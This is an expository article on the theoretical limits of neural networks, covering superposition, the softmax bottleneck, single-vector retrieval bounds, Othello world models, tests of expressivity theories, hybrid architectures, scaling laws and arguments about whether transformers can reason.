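A network can represent a feature, which is a property such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with d activations has at most d directions that are all perpendicular to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks store more than d features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works best when few features are active at once.

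Shi and colleagues give an example with two features and a single activation, h = f₁ − f₂. If each feature is 1 on a random 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂ unless both features are active, which happens on one input in 400. But the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

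High-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a standard proof. Take m random vectors whose d entries are each +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such vectors is their inner product, which is the average of d coin flips worth +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its size exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). This is at most 1, so a suitable set of vectors must exist, as long as

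m ≤ e^(dμ²/4).

| Dimensions | Directions with overlap up to 0.1 | Directions with overlap up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8,192 | 780 million | 4 × 10³⁵ |

For 768 dimensions and an overlap of 0.1, the formula guarantees only six directions, so the table gives 768, the number that can all be perpendicular to each other. In every case, more directions may fit than the table shows, because the proof uses random vectors rather than the best arrangement.

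These numbers depend heavily on the permitted overlap. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) estimated the overlap from the token vectors of dozens of open models and found that it was mostly 0.09 or less in one group. With 8,192 dimensions, lowering the overlap from 0.1 to 0.09 cuts the guaranteed number from 780 million to 16 million. Guha calls the threshold behind the estimate a heuristic, and its extension from tokens to other features a hypothesis.

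Storing features is also easier than reading them. If k features are active at once, their overlaps can distort the reading of each one by up to (k − 1)μ. Garg and colleagues prove that reading every such combination linearly requires a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k², while nonlinear methods need only about k, up to logarithmic factors. For a million features and an error below 0.5, the random construction needs about 5,500 dimensions if five features are active and 88,000 if twenty are.

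Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.011. When a network reads one feature while 19 others are active, their overlaps with it partly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.05. A network could therefore read its features well on ordinary inputs without meeting the worst-case requirement.

Computing new features is even harder. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem that, for certain families of tasks, a fixed-depth network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d yes-or-no features.

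### The softmax bottleneck

The output layer of a language model imposes a stricter limit. It gives each token v the score w_v · h, where h is the final representation and w_v is that token's vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, as attention turns scores into shares. In Llama 3.1 70B, h has 8,192 numbers, but a probability distribution over the model's 128,256 tokens has 128,255 probabilities that can vary freely.

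*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that this mismatch creates an architectural limit. The theorem uses a table A of the logarithms of the correct probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of A is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. If h has d numbers and d < rank(A) − 1, the model gives the wrong distribution for at least one context, whatever its earlier layers do.

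This limit does not stop the model from choosing the right token. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most probable token its correct probability, to any desired accuracy. For example, if the token vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, pointing h at one of them makes its token the most probable. With 128,256 tokens, though, neighbouring vectors are so close that h must be billions of units long to give that token a high probability.

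In practice, a few thousand dimensions seem to be enough. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that performance drops noticeably when the rank of the output layer falls below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size.

The output layer may cause more trouble during training, when gradients pass back through it. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm is lost there. They also trained a model with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one random token. The model learned the language when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 tokens it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each token appeared in about 300 training sequences. Suitable weights exist for any vocabulary, so the failure comes from training and not from expressivity.

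In the larger experiment, a model with a 4,096-dimensional output layer needed only a sixteenth as much training as one restricted to 32 dimensions to reach the same loss. But the restriction also limits which distributions the model can express, so its effect on the gradient may not explain the whole difference. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second output pathway to reduce both problems.

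### Retrieval with one vector per document

Many search systems represent each document and each query as a single vector, or embedding, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions such a system needs if every set of k documents is the right answer to some query.

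Their original argument used sign rank. It starts with a table that has a row for each query and a column for each document, with + where the document is relevant and − where it is not. The sign rank is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with these signs. Inner products of d-dimensional vectors form a table of rank at most d, and subtracting a cut-off score from each row raises the rank by at most 1. So d must be at least the sign rank minus 1 for the scores to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

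This bound turns out to be weak, because the sign rank is at most 2k + 1 however many documents there are. For pairs, four dimensions are enough. Give document number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents 3 and 7, expand

−(t − 3)²(t − 7)² = −441 + 420t − 142t² + 20t³ − t⁴

and use (420, −142, 20, −1) as the query. Documents 3 and 7 score 441, documents 4 and 6 score 432, and all others score less. The same recipe works for every pair.

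The catch is precision. With 50,000 documents, the vectors contain numbers as large as 6 × 10¹⁸, while the relevant documents may win by only 1. Weller and colleagues therefore replaced the argument with one that requires a margin. All vectors have length 1, and every relevant document must outscore every other document by at least 2γ. The queries for different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and a count of how many such points fit in the space gives

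number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, this requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k), even with unlimited dimensions. That is 0.05 for k = 100, so the figures of 425 and 3,296 are based on a margin that no number of dimensions can provide. They also prove that, for n documents, a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to nearly reach the largest margin, so the number needed depends much more on the size of the sets than on the size of the collection.

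Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short documents describing people's tastes. Each of its 1,000 queries is a question about who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents are relevant to it. The relevant documents come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs. The table shows the percentage of relevant documents found in the top 100 results when searching the full collection, and in the top two when searching only those 46.

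| System | Type | Full collection, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed | One vector | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embed | One vector | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| GritLM 7B | One vector | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Promptriever 8B | One vector | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Many vectors | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | Word matching | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The dimension bound does not explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, 12 dimensions were enough for every pair among 46 documents. The single-vector models in the table have 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions.

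Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, point instead to the difficulty of learning the query encoder. They kept each document's vector fixed and searched for the best vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, whereas trained models rarely retrieved more than half. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned single-vector model was perfect on its training queries but found 6.8% of the relevant documents for new ones, while a multi-vector model found 99.8%. They also construct a task that a small ReLU network can solve perfectly but that takes exponentially many statistical queries to learn, for the same reason that parity does.

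Several alternatives to the single-vector architecture avoid its bound. One is a multi-vector system, which keeps one vector per token and matches each query token with its closest counterpart in the document. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that Weller and colleagues did not prove that using multiple vectors helps. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove that it does for ranking, by giving a family of tasks for which single vectors need exponential size and multi-vector embeddings need only polynomial size.

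Word matching works like a vector with one dimension per word, but it depends on the query and document sharing words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms, the score of BM25, a word-matching method, fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 39%. A language model can also read the query and the documents together. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 documents in its prompt, but this method is too slow for searching large collections.

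### A board inside a network

The board game Othello offers a controlled test of whether training on sequences produces a model of the world they describe or, as critics of language models often argue, only surface statistics. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer, Othello-GPT, that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves without ever receiving the board. Probes with a hidden layer accurately recovered the state of the 64 squares from its activations, but linear probes did poorly.

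*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The colour labels fail because the players alternate, so a disc's colour is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot compute an XOR from separate representations of its two inputs. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes work even on a one-layer version of the model.

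Interventions provide the stronger evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that when researchers edited the network's activations to represent a different board, its predicted moves changed to suit that board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) says earlier work indicates that the network updates its board representation and then uses it to select legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support from seven model families. One such network is enough to refute the claim that sequence prediction can never produce a usable internal model, but it does not show that every network trained this way has one.

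### Maps, orbits and fractured representations

Other experiments found incomplete or inconsistent world models. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their outputs contained streets that do not exist. When random detours replaced 1% of the turns, the share of trips that reached their destination fell from nearly all to about two thirds. Models with the same architecture handled detours much better when trained on random walks through the city instead of shortest routes, so the difference came from the training data.

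In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested how models extrapolate after a little training on a new task. If a model has learned an underlying state, such as the position on a board, it should treat inputs with the same state alike. They found that Othello models instead tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal next. This is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which tested whether the network uses the board to predict moves, not whether it uses the board when learning a new task.

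"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a transformer trained on the orbits of planets. It predicted positions well, but when fine-tuned to predict forces, it did not apply Newton's law of gravity. The failure came from the training rather than the architecture, because the law is a short formula that a network can approximate over a bounded range. A different dataset or objective might lead a transformer to the law.

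*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) generalises this concern with the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, that gradient descent tends to split a single concept into redundant pieces and mix up concepts that should be independent. Its main evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and computers randomly varied the underlying networks. Others learned the same pictures by gradient descent. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth and leave the rest intact. Changing weights in the network trained on the same skull mostly distorted the whole picture.

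Both networks have the same architecture and draw nearly the same skull, so their internal representations differ because of how their weights were found. It is still a conjecture that large language models have harmfully fractured representations, because the comparison requires a second network that performs the same task with a cleaner internal organisation, and nobody has one for language.

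## How theoretical predictions compare with trained networks

Researchers usually test a theory of neural networks on tasks that suit it, which makes competing theories hard to compare. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues published a test of seven theories on the same 19 tasks. Where nobody had worked out what a theory implied for a task, they proved the implication themselves. All the predictions concern a transformer of fixed size that answers in a single pass.

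### Seven rules for "easy" and "hard"

Under two of the theories, a task counts as easy if it belongs to AC0 or TC0. Under a third, it counts as easy if a C-RASP program can solve it. Under the sensitivity theory, a task counts as hard if the average number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer grows in proportion to the input length. The sensitivity theory applies to only nine of the tasks.

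The star-free theory describes transformers whose hard attention covers only earlier positions. These recognise exactly the star-free languages, a subset of the regular languages that includes rules about order, such as "every a comes before every b", but not periodic counting, such as "the number of a's is even". Under this theory, the most restrictive, only 8 of the 19 tasks are classed as easy.

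Massively parallel computation (MPC) began as a model of large computer clusters. It splits the input among many machines, each with far too little memory for the whole input. In every round, each machine can perform any computation on its own data and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. A task is easy if a fixed number of rounds is enough. To find the parity of a million bits, for example, 1,000 machines can each compute the parity of 1,000 bits and send it to one machine, which combines the results.

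Rounds in the massively parallel computation (MPC) model correspond roughly to layers, since a protocol with R rounds fits into a transformer with R + 1 layers. But that transformer's width must grow with the input, and the computation at each position may be arbitrarily difficult. Even tracking five shuffled cups is therefore easy in MPC, where each machine can reduce its share of the instructions to a single rearrangement. A transformer of fixed size must fail at this task on long inputs if TC0 ≠ NC1.

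The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model also limits communication but not computation. Only a fixed number of bits and selected tokens can pass from the first part of the input to the second. Majority is hard under this limit because it needs a count. Looking up the 37th item in a list is easy when the request comes at the end, because the choice of tokens can depend on the second part.

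### Three kinds of test

The tasks include majority, parity, looking up items by position, binary addition, nested brackets, repeated retrieval and questions about graphs. Altabaa and colleagues rescaled accuracy on most tasks so that random guessing scored 0% and a perfect result scored 100%, and required a score of at least 90%. On a balanced yes-or-no question, that means getting at least 95% of answers right.

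In one experiment, the researchers trained four-layer transformers on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size. A task counted as easy if at least one of five runs succeeded at size 256, with any number of training examples up to 65,536. In another, they trained models on inputs up to size 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. A task again counted as easy if at least one model succeeded. In a third, they gave the tasks to five language models, including GPT-5, with reasoning switched off, using inputs up to size 128.

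The table shows how many predictions matched the results.

| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Of the theories, C-RASP has the most matches in every column. The last row shows the matches from calling every task hard, which is a useful baseline because most tasks were. This baseline beats every theory on language models, so that column is poor evidence for any of them.

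Predictions of "hard" were much more reliable than predictions of "easy". In the same-size experiment, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct (85%), compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones (57%). For longer inputs, the figures were 79% and 49%. Part of this gap arises because many of the tasks were hard. Another reason is that training can fail even when suitable weights exist, but cannot succeed when none do. Some "easy" predictions are weaker still because they rely on TC0, which is only an upper bound on what transformers can do. In those cases, "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

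A theory can also correctly predict that a task is hard to learn but be wrong about why, because training can fail for many reasons besides the one in the theory.

### Parity, majority and induction

The clearest example is parity, which the transformers failed to learn even for strings of 8 bits. After training on 65,536 examples, their accuracy on those same examples was between 50% and 59%. Weights that compute the parity of 8 bits exist, because one attention head can average the bits and a few hidden units can turn a count between 0 and 8 into its parity. The star-free, AC0 and C-RASP theories all predict that parity is hard, but their limits apply to long strings, so they cannot explain a failure on 8 bits.

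The obstacle must therefore lie in training. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining the failure, although its theorems also concern long strings. The failure depends on the training settings too, since some of the transformers Hahn and Rofin trained did learn the parity of 25 bits.

The results on Majority contradict the predictions of theories built on hard attention. The star-free, AC0 and BAPO theories class Majority as hard, yet the small transformers learned it and still succeeded on inputs eight times longer than any in training. The theorems about hard attention still hold, but trained transformers use soft attention. The contradiction is less direct for BAPO, because its claim is about ever-longer inputs. A count of up to 256 fits into nine bits, so success at this length does not refute that claim. The result does show that BAPO is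 a poor guide to inputs of a few hundred symbols.

In k-hop induction, one hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it. In the string c b a c d a, one hop from the final a goes back to the a in third place and moves to the c after it. A second hop goes back to the c in first place and moves to b. C-RASP cannot do even one hop on inputs of every length, because it cannot pick out positions by their content. Small transformers of every size learned one hop, and this carried over to inputs of length 256 in 5 of the 27 combinations. They managed two hops only at length 8 and never managed three, although transformers with suitable weights can do both.

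Other failures also seemed to come from training. The transformers could not learn to check whether a given link appears in a list when they were trained only on the final answer. When the given link came before the list and training also marked whether each listed link matched it, they succeeded at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. Accuracy on binary addition varied widely between runs and improved with more data, which suggests that larger training sets would have changed the result.

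Predictions that a task is easy can also be unreliable. Training succeeded on the parity of two or three fixed, hidden positions, but at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each input size of 64 bits or more. For brackets of one type nested to any depth, only one run, in one of the 27 combinations, generalised to the longest inputs, even though C-RASP has a simple program for the task.

The language models failed at the majority task on long inputs, although a four-layer transformer can learn it. This suggests that the cause is their training or the way they split text into tokens, not a limit of the architecture. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size tested. The five models date from 2024 to early 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

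### A model designed from expressivity theory

Theory can also guide the design of new architectures. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with recurrent layers because the two have complementary limits. A recurrent layer reads tokens in order and updates a memory of fixed size. It can track shuffled cups through any number of swaps, but it cannot recall an arbitrary item from a list too long to fit in its memory. Attention can retrieve the item but probably cannot track the cups on long inputs.

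The recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet layers. At each token, the layer shrinks its memory slightly, multiplies it by a matrix of the form I − 2βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β is between 0 and 1, and then adds new information. For k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1, this matrix swaps two memory cells, so (3, 7) becomes (7, 3). Without the factor of 2, it replaces both values with their average, giving (5, 5), which loses their order. Training can still process many tokens in parallel because each update is linear in the memory.

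Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Their example is a program that repeatedly swaps five variables, then uses one of them to look up a bit in a long list. The hybrid can track the variables with its recurrent layers and fetch the bit with attention. In a small experiment, the hybrid remained almost perfect as the number of swaps rose to 128, while a transformer and a purely recurrent network got worse. Removing the factor of 2 reduced the hybrid's accuracy to 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

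They then trained Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion weights, on about 6 trillion tokens. It closely follows Olmo 3, an existing transformer of the same size, but recurrent layers replace three out of every four attention layers. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after 49% fewer tokens, and its loss on web text after 35% fewer. Later results were mixed:

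| Test | Stage of training | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | After pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code | After pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Mathematics | After mid-training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | After mid-training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| RULER (retrieval from 64,000 tokens) | After long-context training, same method | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| MMLU | After preference training | 69.1 | 73.6 |
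| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | After preference training | 20.4 | 10.2 |

The theory's main example was running code, but code was one of the areas where the hybrid was behind after pretraining, and its later lead there was small. The hybrid also did worse on long mathematical reasoning. Merrill and colleagues expect training data adapted to the hybrid to help, and they found that its results were sensitive to software settings.

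### Should designers maximise expressivity?

Merrill and colleagues argue that an architecture should be able to represent as many natural problems as possible, as long as it remains trainable and scalable. They say the extra freedom does little harm because training already favours simple solutions, whereas older statistical advice was to restrict a model to prevent overfitting.

Evidence against the thesis could be a more expressive architecture that is just as easy to train but learns no faster from text, or a gain that remains after the extra expressivity is removed. The paper's own experiments come close to the second. In models with about a billion weights, the hybrid with the factor of 2 had an average loss of 0.669 bits per byte on a set of benchmarks, compared with 0.682 for the transformer. The hybrid without this factor, which the theory treats as important for tracking state,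 had a loss of 0.667. The benefit on ordinary text therefore does not seem to come from the ability to swap.

They acknowledge the conflict but note that the weaker version might still solve some problems that transformers cannot. A comparison with Mamba2, a recurrent layer whose computations stay within TC0, fits the thesis better, since a hybrid built from it had a loss of 0.698. But Mamba2 also differs from Gated DeltaNet in other ways. The thesis is also hard to refute because it requires that an architecture remain trainable, so its defenders can blame any failure on training unless someone measures trainability separately.

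### Scaling laws

Some theories predict a number instead of a verdict of "easy" or "hard". The best-known examples are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and its training data. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other quantities come from fitting the formula to many training runs. With β = 0.22, which is close to the values below, ten times as much data reduces the last term by about 40%, and halving it takes about 23 times as much.

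Merrill and colleagues fitted this law to models with up to about a billion weights and used it to predict the loss of much larger ones. For Olmo Hybrid, they predicted 2.142 and measured 2.136, an error of 0.28%. For a transformer with 32 billion weights, they predicted 2.05 and measured 2.02, an error of 1.69%. Much of the loss barely changes with size, so the errors are larger relative to the part that does. Between the transformers with 7 and 32 billion weights, the loss fell by 0.15, while the law predicted a fall of 0.11.

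Researchers can fit a scaling law's exponents to measurements, but Simon and colleagues write that no existing theory can reliably predict them from the data and the architecture. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation that treats text as a mixture of many separate tasks. In their account, the k-th most common task appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and a model learns the tasks in order of frequency.

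If a model has learned the n most common tasks, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to n^−α. If each task takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, which gives the term A/N^α. If learning each task takes a fixed number of relevant tokens, n grows like D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss from limited data falls like D^(−α/(α+1)). So the theory predicts that β = α/(α+1).

The fits by Merrill and colleagues allow a check of this relation:

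| Architecture | Measured α | Predicted β | Measured β | Prediction too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.201 | 0.213 | 6% |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.219 | 16% |
| Recurrent only | 0.183 | 0.155 | 0.227 | 32% |

The fitted exponents are very uncertain, so these errors do not refute the theory, but the results give it little support for models other than the transformer.

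Merrill and colleagues extended the same model to explain why the ability to track variables might help with unrelated text. They assume that an architecture can fully express only some of the tasks, and that learning the others takes more tokens. Greater expressivity should then lower B, the coefficient of the data term, without changing the exponents. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, a difference larger than the uncertainty. At that exponent, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to make the data term equally small.

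The extended model predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. If an architecture couldn't express 10% of tasks and each of those needed 100 times as many tokens, B would be about 18% higher than for an architecture that could express them all. The measured gap is 13%, but nobody has measured the share of such tasks or how many more tokens they need, and many other values would fit the gap.

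### Choosing a learning rate for a larger network

The learning rate is the step size in training. Finding the best value by trial and error takes a lot of compute for a large model. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives rules for reusing a value found on a small model.

A rough calculation shows that wider networks need lower learning rates. The optimisers that train most language models change each weight by about the learning rate η each step, whatever the size of its gradient. The changes to a hidden unit's weights tend to line up with its inputs, so if it has m inputs of size about 1, its weighted sum changes by about mη. With η = 0.001, this is about 0.26 for a width of 256 and 4.1 for a width of 4,096. To keep the change the same size, the wider network needs a rate 16 times lower for these weights. μP sets their rate to a constant divided by the width, so the best constant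 should be the same for both networks.

When transformers of different widths were trained on Wikipedia articles, the best learning rate fell with width under the usual rules but stayed nearly constant under μP. Simon and colleagues show this in a plot but do not quantify the error. They also note that the theory describes infinitely wide networks. It does not fully explain why the best rate already settles at practical widths, although later work suggests that a few measurable properties of the network stabilise quickly.

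### The edge of stability

The learning rate also limits how sharply the loss can curve where training takes place. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½aw², where w is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa at every step. If η = 0.01 and a = 190, the factor is −0.9, so w changes sign each time but shrinks. If a = 210, the factor is −1.1 and w grows without limit. The boundary is a = 2/η, which is 200 here.

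In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness, or largest curvature of the loss, in three kinds of network while training them on CIFAR-10 photographs. The sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value while the loss continued to fall. If the loss were purely quadratic, training would diverge once the sharpness exceeded 2/η. In real networks, the weights start to oscillate, and the growing oscillations push them towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness. Simon and colleagues report that equations based on this effect closely predict the path of the weights, though they give no single error figure.

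These results concern gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step. Simon and colleagues say the extension to small batches and more complicated optimisers is unfinished. Theorists have also not yet explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

Networks with different architectures and training data sometimes develop similar internal representations. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts that this similarity increases as models improve. They found that better language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. Image generators with different architectures can also produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

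Researchers have no agreed way to measure the error in this prediction because they have no agreed measure of similarity. Suppose one network places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so they match perfectly on a measure based on neighbours but not on one based on distances. Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 result that the apparent convergence depends crucially on which measure researchers use, and they list the conditions under which networks converge as an open question.

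### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. The theory would predict averages and other large-scale quantities instead of tracking every weight. Their evidence includes simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, empirical laws, rules for settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that recurs across architectures. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology.

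They also describe the discretisation hypothesis, an assumption behind much of this work. It holds that real networks approximate infinitely large ones, and that finite size saves resources but usually worsens performance. The hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a benefit that could not be obtained any other way.

Critics reply that the theory has had few practical uses. The most prominent is μP, and engineers can reach similar rules by experiment or by a short calculation with simple linear networks. Much of the other work explains facts that experimenters had already found. Critics also consider learning mechanics too narrow to be a theory of deep learning as a whole, because even a successful version would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned.

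Simon and colleagues accept that theory plays little part in everyday practice, but argue that partial theories are already useful. They cite scaling laws, which help companies decide how to allocate computing power, and optimisers with theoretical motivations. However, researchers discovered the scaling laws by measurement, so the laws' usefulness shows that training is regular, not that anyone can derive its behaviour. On present evidence, the critics are right about theory's small role in practice, though the regularities give good reason to keep looking for a theory. Predicting the scaling exponents for a new kind of data before training on it would support the case for theory much more strongly than another explanation of known results.

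### Whether these laws imply a ceiling

Of these laws, only the scaling law includes anything like a limit on performance. As N and D grow indefinitely, the loss approaches E, which researchers call the irreducible loss. Part of E comes from unpredictability in the text itself. For example, if a document records fair coin flips, no predictor can have an average loss below one bit per flip.

E could also include loss from tasks that an architecture cannot learn fully. In the model that Merrill and colleagues use, greater expressivity can lower E, but they found no clear difference in E between architectures. The estimate is extrapolated from finite models and applies to one kind of training data and one training method, so it does not set a limit for neural networks in general.

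A floor on the average loss is also a poor guide to which abilities a model can gain. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then falls by only 0.000002, far less than the error of 0.03 in the prediction for the 32-billion-weight transformer. The power law does imply diminishing returns, since each further reduction in loss takes more data and weights than the last.

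At the edge of stability, 2/η limits the curvature of the loss, where η is the learning rate, so a smaller learning rate allows higher curvature. This does not limit what the network can compute. μP concerns how to train a network of a given width. If representations do converge, networks will become more alike as they improve, but convergence does not determine how good they can become.

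## Strong claims about limits, examined premise by premise

Getting from a theorem about networks to a claim about what AI can do requires other premises, which people often leave unstated. Six well-known arguments for limits are easier to judge when every premise is written out and marked as proved or unproved. The same is true of arguments for the opposite claim, that networks can learn anything.

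### "Transformers are in TC0, so they cannot reason"

1. In a single pass, a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. (Proved.)
2. Reasoning requires solving problems outside TC0. (Unproved.)
3. A language model has only a single pass in which to answer. (False for models that write a chain of thought.)
4. Therefore language models cannot reason.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, wrote on a slide in his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, that language models have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output" and "do not really reason". In their 2026 survey, Yuan and colleagues write that failures at exact, rule-based tasks arise from "fundamental architectural properties, not merely from training or data deficiencies", but they accept that a chain of thought lifts the bounds that apply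 to a single pass.

Some tasks exceed this limit, and proving it requires no unproved assumptions. One is deciding which player can win from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size. A computer whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can simulate a transformer's single pass, and complexity theorists have proved that Hex needs more memory than that. Every log-precision transformer of fixed depth therefore gets some positions wrong on large enough boards. This doesn't show that transformers cannot reason, because people can reason and they can't name the winner on a huge board at a glance either.

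The bound also gives little idea of how much such networks can do. Lance Fortnow wrote in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that he would find it incredibly surprising if TC0 contained P, but that progress in AI had shown that these circuits are "far more powerful than we would ever have expected". He compared trained weights to the extra information that a nonuniform family of circuits can have built in. One reader objected that such a family has separate information for each input length, while a model uses the same weights for every length. The objection is fair, but it concerns how to classify the models, not what they can do.

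Yuan and colleagues reply that writing out steps helps only partly, because harder tasks need longer chains of steps. But every computer needs more steps for larger problems, and this growth would limit reasoning only if the necessary chains became too long to write.

Their survey also argues that a network's output changes gradually, whereas exact tasks have sudden jumps, such as the carry when two digits add up to ten or more. But digits are whole numbers, so the network only has to be right at whole numbers. For a digit sum s, ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10) gives the carry exactly, since it equals 0 when s is 9 or less and 1 when s is 10 or more.

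Another of the survey's arguments is that an error ε can grow to L^k · ε over k steps, where L is the factor by which one step can magnify an error. With L = 2 and ε = 0.001, the bound after ten steps is about 1. But this is an upper limit on the error, so it cannot prove that a network fails. For example, if each step rounds its result to the nearest whole number, an error of 0.001 disappears immediately.

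### "Errors compound, so long answers are doomed"

LeCun used the same lecture to argue that models which write one token at a time cannot produce long correct answers:

1. Each token has a probability ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. This probability is the same for every token, whatever came before. (Unproved.)
3. Once outside, the answer cannot become correct again. (Depends on what counts as an error.)
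4. Therefore an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − ε)^n.

The conclusion follows by multiplication. With ε = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the probability is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045% (one in 22,000). LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Another version of his slide, which PPC Land quotes, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors".

Without independence, the average error rate no longer determines the chance that a text contains no errors. If one token in 1,000 is wrong on average but errors come in bursts of 100, a text of 10,000 tokens contains 0.1 bursts on average, and about 90% of such texts contain no errors. Dependence can also make errors more frequent as a text gets longer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a model in which earlier mistakes raise the probability of later ones,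 and the error rate at token t is about ε(1 + c)^(t−1). If ε and c are both 0.001, the rate rises from 0.1% at the start to about 15% by the 5,000th token. The paper does not fit c to any real system.

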